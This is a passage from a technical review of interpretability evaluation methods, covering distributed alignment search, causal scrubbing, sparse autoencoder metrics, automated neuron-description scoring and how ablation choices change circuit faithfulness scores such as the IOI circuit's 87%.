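DAS chooses its rotation to maximise IIA, the same measure later used as evidence. A rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 adjustable parameters, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues report IIA on the training data for both experiments. Later work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), scores the finished rotation on interventions that were not used to find it.

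As another kind of check, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which had 50% accuracy on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains more accidental structure to search through. They took the result as a sign that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The size of the searched space also affects the score, so a researcher should compare an IIA with one from an untrained network of the same size.

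### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and predict a new output, whereas in causal scrubbing they keep the variable, change everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, and predict that the output will stay the same. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They developed it to test quantitatively claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

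Suppose a researcher claims that a component passes only one piece of information to later layers, which is whether the sum has a carry. Its activation on 17 + 25 should then be interchangeable with its activation on 38 + 46, or on any other sum with a carry. The test picks such a sum at random, copies the component's activation on it into the model's run on 17 + 25, and checks whether the model still answers 42. Components with no role in the hypothesis receive activations from any sum, with or without a carry. If the hypothesis has several steps, the test works backwards from the output and draws a separate random prompt for each input to each step, choosing only from prompts that match in the ways the hypothesis requires.

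Chan and colleagues report the result as the share of the model's loss that survives. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, so lower is better:

loss recovered = (L(random) − L(scrubbed)) ÷ (L(random) − L(model))

L(random) is the loss from scoring each answer against the model's output for another, randomly chosen prompt. If L(random) is 5.0, the intact model's loss is 3.0 and the scrubbed model's loss is 3.4, the hypothesis recovers (5.0 − 3.4) ÷ (5.0 − 3.0), or 80%. The formula has the same form as normalised faithfulness but uses a different baseline.

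Scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation mainly because it also tests the inside of the circuit. Mean ablation leaves the circuit's own activations unchanged, so a "carry" component that actually passed on every digit would not lower the score. Under scrubbing, it would pass on the digits of 38 and 46, and the answer would be wrong. The replacement values also make scrubbing a stricter test. Averaging over sums with and without a carry gives a halfway value that later layers may ignore, while a resampled activation gives them a definite carry that is often false. Mueller and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues for another advantage, that each component only receives values it would produce on some real prompt, though the combination of values can still be one that no prompt produces.

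Scrubbing's extra strictness requires more computation than mean ablation, which needs only about one run per prompt. In scrubbing, every branch of the hypothesis has its own prompt, so a hypothesis with three levels and four inputs at each step needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts to compute one output. The researcher must repeat this many times to average out the random draws. The researcher must also specify exactly what each part represents so that a program can find matching prompts. The test cases in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* posts were correspondingly small: how a small language model continues a pattern seen earlier in the text, and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

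A vague hypothesis can pass easily. If the researcher claims that the component holds both numbers in full, only the same addition problem qualifies as a replacement, so nothing changes and the loss recovered is 100%. The score is informative only if the reader also knows how much the hypothesis allowed the test to replace.

### The dormant pathway

DAS looks for a direction along which the two prompts' activations differ and along which an edit changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. In that case, the swap creates a variable the model wasn't using.

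Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ passes the input to the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the counterfactual, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base value of h₃ with the counterfactual value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is correct for the counterfactual input.

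The next swap is along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The counterfactual is further along this diagonal only because its h₁ is larger. The swap moves the base by that difference, which raises h₁ and h₂ together and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction scores as well as h₃ on IIA, even though it works by setting h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never has in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they used DAS to find a single direction that encodes whether the recipient's name comes first or second. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which had no significant role in the original circuit analysis, and in the residual stream just after that layer. Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference when they swapped in the opposite position. At 0%, the logit difference is unchanged, and above 100%, the wrong name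 has the higher logit on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
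| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden space can't affect anything downstream. If the MLP direction were genuine, removing its inert part should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. Swapping all of the MLP's activations at once slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, swapping the direction, the direction without its inert part, or all the activations had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads known to send the position signal write to the residual-stream direction.

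A held-out test does not catch this problem, because the figures in the table already come from test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The DAS direction often changed the fact, but swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

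Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the evidence and the word "illusion". They note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that performs the task 91.6% of the time. They routinely see much higher values in their own work, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca, and would regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. The objection about flip rate also applies less to the Eiffel Tower experiment, where success meant changing the model's answer.

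Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects genuine variables. In the copying network, they remove the part of h₃ that the output ignores and swap along the remaining vector. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the real direction looks illusory. They get 1.8 because they did not rescale the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, which they say Makelov and colleagues' code includes, the output is 5, although a footnote in the reply predicts a larger discrepancy. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and both remaining vectors lie along it. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the test did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

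The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a variable. Wu and colleagues attribute the dormant pathway to the geometry of the network's representations, and note that one computation can implement the same function in several ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. If faithfulness means matching what the model computes in ordinary runs, the objection from Makelov and colleagues holds, because the swap puts the MLP into a state that it doesn't normally enter. Swapping the whole component is a check that takes little compute, and a large gap between its effect and that of swapping only the chosen direction is a warning that the direction may be illusory.

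### Maps without restrictions

DAS uses rotations because many researchers believe that networks encode information linearly, along directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task.

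The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that it has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables, and that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are. Its two most important assumptions are that, in each layer, different inputs always produce different activations and every possible output can be reached from some activation. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can itself identify the exact input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply an activation from which the network produces that output.

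Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, replacing the rotation with reversible neural networks. On the equality task, the drop that Geiger and colleagues had seen in the later layers disappeared, so the variable's apparent location in the first layer depended on allowing only rotations. With the most complex map, even an untrained network had an IIA above 80%.

They also tested Pythia models on IOI. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task but could still be aligned with the algorithm. Models of all sizes reached 100% IIA with random weights. IIA from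 a rotation followed the 410-million-parameter model's actual performance much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

The maps in these experiments had passed a held-out test, but the test reused names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low because the map had learned facts about particular names. This is the strongest available answer to their theorem, as they acknowledge. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on held-out names therefore helps guard against an overpowered map, but not against a dormant pathway, which persisted with new names in GPT-2.

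Another answer is to keep the linear restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies from the wider literature as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Researchers may miss those concepts if they allow only rotations, but they will find whatever the algorithm contains if they allow any transformation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise and recommend deciding case by case which transformations to allow.

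Linear maps have a related problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an algorithm in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent English model does this, but a model may have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the number of the verb. A linear map can link these directions, so that swapping in a sentence about a woman pushes the verb towards the plural. The network then passes the interchange test even though it doesn't run the algorithm.

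The trick resembles Makelov and colleagues' diagonal, but here the model uses the direction controlling the output in ordinary runs, so a check for dormant directions would not be enough to rule it out. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the compatible point that such agreement need not show where in the network each variable is. However, calling a feature a parasite requires knowing that the model doesn't itself connect the two directions, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that such independence is hard to define in a deep network.

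## Scores for sparse features and their written descriptions

Distributed alignment search can only look for a variable that a researcher has already proposed, whereas researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break a model's activations into features and interpret those features afterwards. They have to check that the features together preserve what the model uses, and that each feature's written description, such as "words about contracts", matches when the feature is active.

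### Putting an SAE inside the model

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero value by that feature's direction in activation space and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping most feature values at zero.

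Researchers usually report three numbers for a trained SAE:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the average squared distance between x and x̂, divided by the average squared distance between x and the mean activation. A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that always output the mean would score 0.
- The number of active features, often written L0, is the average count of non-zero features per token. Fewer is better, because a reader has fewer features to make sense of.
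- Loss recovered is the result of a substitution test. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, overwrites x with x̂ at every token, lets the later layers continue from there, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token.

Explained variance treats an error in any direction as equally bad, although later layers may ignore one direction and depend heavily on another. An SAE could explain 95% of the variance and still lose the detail that decides the next word. The substitution test would detect that. Its formula is the normalised one for circuits, with losses in place of logit differences:

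loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(SAE)) ÷ (L(zero) − L(model))

L(zero) is the loss when the researcher sets the activation to zero. Causal scrubbing has a score of the same name but a different baseline. Researchers need to report the number of active features alongside the other two scores, because 768 independent directions are enough to rebuild any list of 768 numbers exactly. An SAE that used that many at once could score 100% without simplifying anything.

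Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with the SAE inserted, and 12.0 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.3) ÷ (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.7 ÷ 9.0, or 96.7%. Even a poor reconstruction can score high on this metric, because zeroing a residual-stream activation destroys nearly everything the model has computed about the text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 means that a typical probability falls from 5.0% to 3.7%, a drop of about a quarter.

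The baseline also makes the scores of different SAEs fall within a narrow range. A second SAE with a loss of 3.1 increases the loss by a third as much as the first, yet it scores only about two points higher, at 98.9%. If the researcher used the mean activation as the baseline and that baseline had a loss of 4.5, the first SAE would score 80%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI converted the rise in loss into training compute. Loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so each loss corresponds to an amount of compute. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Measured against zeroing the activations, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

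The 0.3 in the worked example is large by this standard too. Early OpenAI research on scaling found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute. On that curve, a model with a loss of 3.3 was trained with about 15% of the compute used for a model with a loss of 3.0. The conversion depends on the curve and describes only average loss. A model with an SAE inserted may fail on different text from a model that had less training.

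### Whether better reconstruction makes a better SAE

Designers of new SAEs have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark SAEBench to test whether this also improves the other properties people want from an SAE. They scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Some test whether a few features can identify a concept in text, and others test whether ablating the features for one concept leaves related concepts unaffected.

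One of the measures covers feature absorption, a fault that reconstruction scores can't detect. Suppose a feature is active on words beginning with S, but not on "snake", because a separate snake feature is active there and its direction already includes information about the first letter. The SAE reconstructs the activation just as well with one fewer active feature. But anyone who uses the S feature to find words beginning with S will miss "snake".

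Karvonen and colleagues found that gains in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably carry over to the other measures. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained with nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. It was slightly worse than other designs on the standard measures but substantially better at keeping concepts apart, and its advantage grew with SAE size. Someone who chose an SAE by loss recovered would therefore have missed the better tool for removing a single concept. Loss recovered is still worth reporting, because features can identify concepts well while leaving out much of what the model computes.

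### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network. To trace a computation from prompt to output, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model built from features.

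With the largest transcoder, the replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same top next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

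An attribution graph shows how strongly each part of this corrected model influences the others. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Ameisen and colleagues score it in two ways:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be followed back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The rest starts at error terms.
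- The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs, finds the share that comes from tokens or features instead of error terms, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

In an example graph with one token, one feature and one output, the output gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error term. The feature gets 75% of its input from the token and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.8), or 0.78. Completeness counts the explained share of a node's input even if that input traces back to an error term earlier in the path. The replacement score multiplies the explained shares along the path, so it falls much faster as the chain of features gets longer.

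The error terms make the graph's output match the model's exactly even if the transcoder has learned nothing, so the match is no evidence of faithfulness. Both scores would be poor in that case, but they are less useful for judging what is missing. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't show how the model computed it, and an error term with 10% of the influence might contain the one step a reader wanted to understand. Neither score penalises the graph for keeping attention weights fixed, although choosing which tokens to attend to can be the main part of a task like IOI. Error terms also stay constant when a researcher changes a feature, whereas the real MLPs would respond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also altered features in the original model and checked whether the downstream effects matched the graph.

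### Predicting a neuron's activity from its description

The scores so far would be the same if every feature had a meaningless label. To score the labels, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised a test in which one language model has to use a description written by another. They applied it to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, and later researchers adopted it for SAE features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

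1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these texts and the neuron's activations to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description and some text to GPT-4 acting as a "simulator", which predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations across all the tokens. This is the simulation score.

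A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The simulator doesn't have to get the scale right, since doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

The score depends heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score on a mixture of highly activating and random texts.

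Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht give an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. In the same layer, a search for directions that would be easy to describe found some with an average of 0.718. Because the search adjusted each direction to raise its own score, the higher average needs the same caution as an IIA that DAS has maximised.

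Predicting when a neuron is active does not show what the neuron does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help to count sentences. Bills and colleagues had a more direct test for this, which substitutes the simulator's predictions for the neuron's real activations and lets the model run on:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) ÷ D(mean)

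D is the average change in the model's output distribution, measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence. D(simulated) is the change when the predictions replace the neuron's activations, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average replaces them. If the two changes are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Replacing activations this way is the same kind of substitution as inserting an SAE, and it takes much more compute than calculating a correlation. Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used it.

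Later audits gave reasons to doubt the proxy. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of the top 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons, as scored by GPT-4, as yes-or-no predictions of activity. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur. They also found that a description could have a high simulation score and still be wrong about the neuron's causal role.

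A likely reason for the low precision is that scoring penalizes broad descriptions only lightly. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad but matches every activating text. It fails only on other uses of "stop", and a test set of top-activating and random texts may contain very few of these.

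### Scores without the description

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so researchers with millions of SAE features to label often use two tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads a description and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both tests use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on passages that activate the feature and the accuracy on passages that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

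*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) found that the way software builds these passages can reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results for a set of SAE features in GPT-2 small. Its activating passages are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token. The software marks the tokens with strong activations, so it nearly always marks the ninth. In passages that don't activate the feature, it marks other tokens, and more of them, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating passages.

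Chen wrote simple rules that use these patterns and ignore both the description and the words in the passage:

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | Yes if the ninth token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma 2 features | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
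| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Active on the first five texts, inactive on the rest | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy, and the last gives a correlation. The ninth-token result is the least certain, because Neuronpedia does not store the marks and Chen had to rebuild them from code, partly guessing the version. When Chen assumed random positions for the marks on non-activating passages, the ninth-token rule's score dropped to 0.880. The counting rule does not depend on the marks' positions. Chen also found that *delphi*, EleutherAI's current scoring software, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and that it had shown 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature to the model that wrote the description.

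The last row concerns the data that Bills and colleagues released. Each neuron's file lists its five most activating texts first, so a rule can use the order. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 made its predictions without access to the order. The result still shows that a correlation of 0.160 is not evidence of skill at picking out the right tokens.

A rule can score well without that skill. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 on one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. A rule that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second has a correlation of 0.38 with the real values, although it doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same text. A pooled correlation mixes credit for identifying the right text and the right token. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within texts separately.

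The choice between the two also affects comparisons between simulators. On the 400 neurons, a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. Most of Jev's lead came from ranking whole texts better. On a correlation of ranks instead of values, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, 0.083 to 0.074.

Chen found little sign that the language models used the shortcuts, though few passages could test this. For each model, 11 activating passages had an unmarked ninth token, so the rule would wrongly reject them. The three models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. Removing the position cue also did not clearly change which features scored best. Jev's scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on ordinary web text, cut so that the activation could fall anywhere. This was a small test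 with one scorer, and Chen says it does not rule out harm to the rankings.

The level of a score is harder to defend. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the lower figure is better evidence that it used the descriptions. A rule that always predicts activity at the centre scored above 0.7 on Neuronpedia's passages, while the best fixed position scored only 0.015 on the ordinary text. When Chen gave Jev descriptions that belonged to other features, its score on the ordinary text fell to 0.013. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.194 on the same text with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. These gaps show that both models were using the descriptions.

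Training on such passages makes the problem worse. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's data to predict a feature's activity from a description and a passage, and it scored 0.526 on new features. An identical network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The first network scored only 0.193 on the ordinary text. Papers should therefore report a simulation or fuzzing score alongside the best score available without the description and the score with shuffled descriptions.

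### Two percentages for readable neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Bills on the 2023 study and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons in language models are far easier to understand than researchers had assumed. The essay includes a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and a "neuron pole" is one of those two signs. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes, Cammarata says that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including many whose job has minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

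News reports compared the 90% with a figure of about 2% from 2023, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes as the share of neurons judged readable. Mowshowitz objected that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison, and the two figures do measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2 XL neurons (5,203 of them) whose descriptions had a top-and-random simulation score above 0.7, meaning the predictions accounted for about half of the variance in activity. The 90% comes from judgements about whether a pole's activity has one central theme.

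A third figure helps separate the causes. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| | 2023 study | 2026 re-examination | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
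| Criterion | Simulation score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with small offshoots allowed |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better descriptions and a more permissive criterion. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The further rise to 90% may reflect a real difference between the models, but some of it could also come from counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated would count as one unit with two meanings in GPT-2 XL, but as two units with one meaning each in Qwen3.

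Cammarata supports the new criterion with examples. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a theme that only fits the original examples, because we can use the description to predict which new images should and should not activate the neuron.

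Other examples are harder to judge. Cammarata describes a language neuron that first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalisation and counts the result as one job with offshoots. The same neuron could pass his audit but get a poor simulation score, because a simulator given the description "detects 'iy'" would miss "do it yourself", and one given "detects do-it-yourself projects" would miss other words containing "iy".

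*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such disagreements are common. Researchers call a unit monosemantic, or single-meaning, on at least five grounds: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description fits it, it has one causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The 2023 threshold tested whether a short description fits, while Cammarata's audit is closer to a test of whether the inputs are coherent. He seems to find the term itself unhelpful. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and preferring to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

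IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic (having more than one meaning). According to the Hindustan Times, he was also concerned that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron may do something important only in combination with another, and counting labelled neurons wouldn't reveal that.

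Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper. Simulation scores for his new descriptions on ordinary text, with shuffled descriptions as a control, would make the 2023 and 2026 figures comparable. Ablation scores would go further by testing whether the descriptions are good enough to replace the neurons while the model runs.

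## The same circuit measured in different ways

The two percentages for readable neurons come from different models and different criteria, but circuit scores can vary just as widely when the model, task and circuit stay the same. Miller and colleagues retested several published circuits to see how much the testing method matters, concentrating on the IOI circuit and its score of 87%.

### Six choices in an ablation test

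Miller and colleagues describe any ablation test of a circuit in terms of six choices. They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Layers, heads, neurons or sparse features | Heads | No comparison |
| Component: what to overwrite | A part's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), or one complete path from input to output (a branch) | Nodes | Much higher with edges |
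| Value: what to put in its place | Zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt | Average | Lower with another prompt's activation |
| Token positions: where to ablate | Follow the positions named in the circuit, or treat all positions alike | Follow them | Lower with all positions alike |
| Direction: which way to change the signal | Remove the original signal, or restore it in a run on the counterfactual prompt | Remove | No comparison |
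| Set: which parts to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | No comparison |

They measured the effect of only three of these choices on the 87%. They kept granularity fixed, and for direction and set they discuss what each combination tests. Removing the original signal from everything outside the circuit gives the usual faithfulness test, and removing it from the circuit gives the reverse. In a run on the counterfactual prompt, restoring the original signal in the circuit should bring back the right answer, and restoring it everywhere else should not. Restoring the circuit is a looser test than ablating the rest, because the restored signal can reach the output through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

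The choice of component to ablate made the most troubling difference. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. In that test, each head in the circuit still receives the output of every earlier head in the circuit, even along connections that the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, which comes closest to testing the circuit as specified. The median score over the prompts was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, which the figure of 87% does not show. The extra connections had apparently been reducing the logit difference.

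The score fell instead when Miller and colleagues changed the replacement value from the average activation over prompts about three other people to the activation from a single such prompt. The drop was statistically clear when they ablated heads but not when they ablated connections. As in causal scrubbing, a single prompt's activation probably gives the model specific false information.

Treating all token positions alike also lowered the IOI score. For the circuit that completes Python documentation, however, following the specified positions lowered the score, which suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at positions its discoverers had not listed. Because the effect can go in either direction, no standard correction can convert a score from one method into a score from the other.

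Even with all six choices fixed, the score depended on the prompts. It was higher when the giver's name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when the recipient's did, so the 87% depends partly on the mix of the two orders. The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged the replacement activations over more counterfactual prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template, and an average over so few probably still contains information about particular names.

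### Averaging over prompts

Researchers must still combine the measured logit differences into one percentage. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing on each prompt and then averaging the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score from the same runs.

An example with two prompts shows how this can happen:

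| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25 ÷ 2.25, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is (75% + 300%) ÷ 2, or 187.5%. Neither figure shows that the circuit differed from the model by one logit on each prompt, falling short on one and overshooting on the other.

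The average of the ratios gives every prompt equal weight, while the ratio of the averages weights each prompt by the model's own logit difference, which favours prompts on which the model is confident. Here the 75% counts eight times as much as the 300%, so the ratio of the averages is 100%.

A worse problem with equal weighting is that a prompt's percentage can become huge when the model is nearly undecided. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.01 instead of 0.5, that prompt's ratio would be 15,000% and the average of the ratios about 7,500%. The ratio of the averages would only rise to 112%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, and neither average shows this spread. A researcher who wants a single number in which errors can't cancel could take the absolute gap between the circuit and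 the model on each prompt, then average those gaps. In the original example, the result is 1 logit, whereas the gap between the circuit's average and the model's is 0.

### Optimising the replacement value

Replacing an ablated component's activation with zero, an average or its activation on another prompt is a convention, and the choice between them can change the result considerably. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the choice less arbitrary by using an optimiser to find the replacement value that lets the model perform best without the component.

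They distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. The model loses information that the component carried about the prompt (deletion), and the replacement can supply false information (spoofing). For example, if a head's activation is replaced with one from a prompt about Anna and Peter, later layers may process the current prompt as though it were about them. The layers may also receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and respond incoherently. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needs the component.

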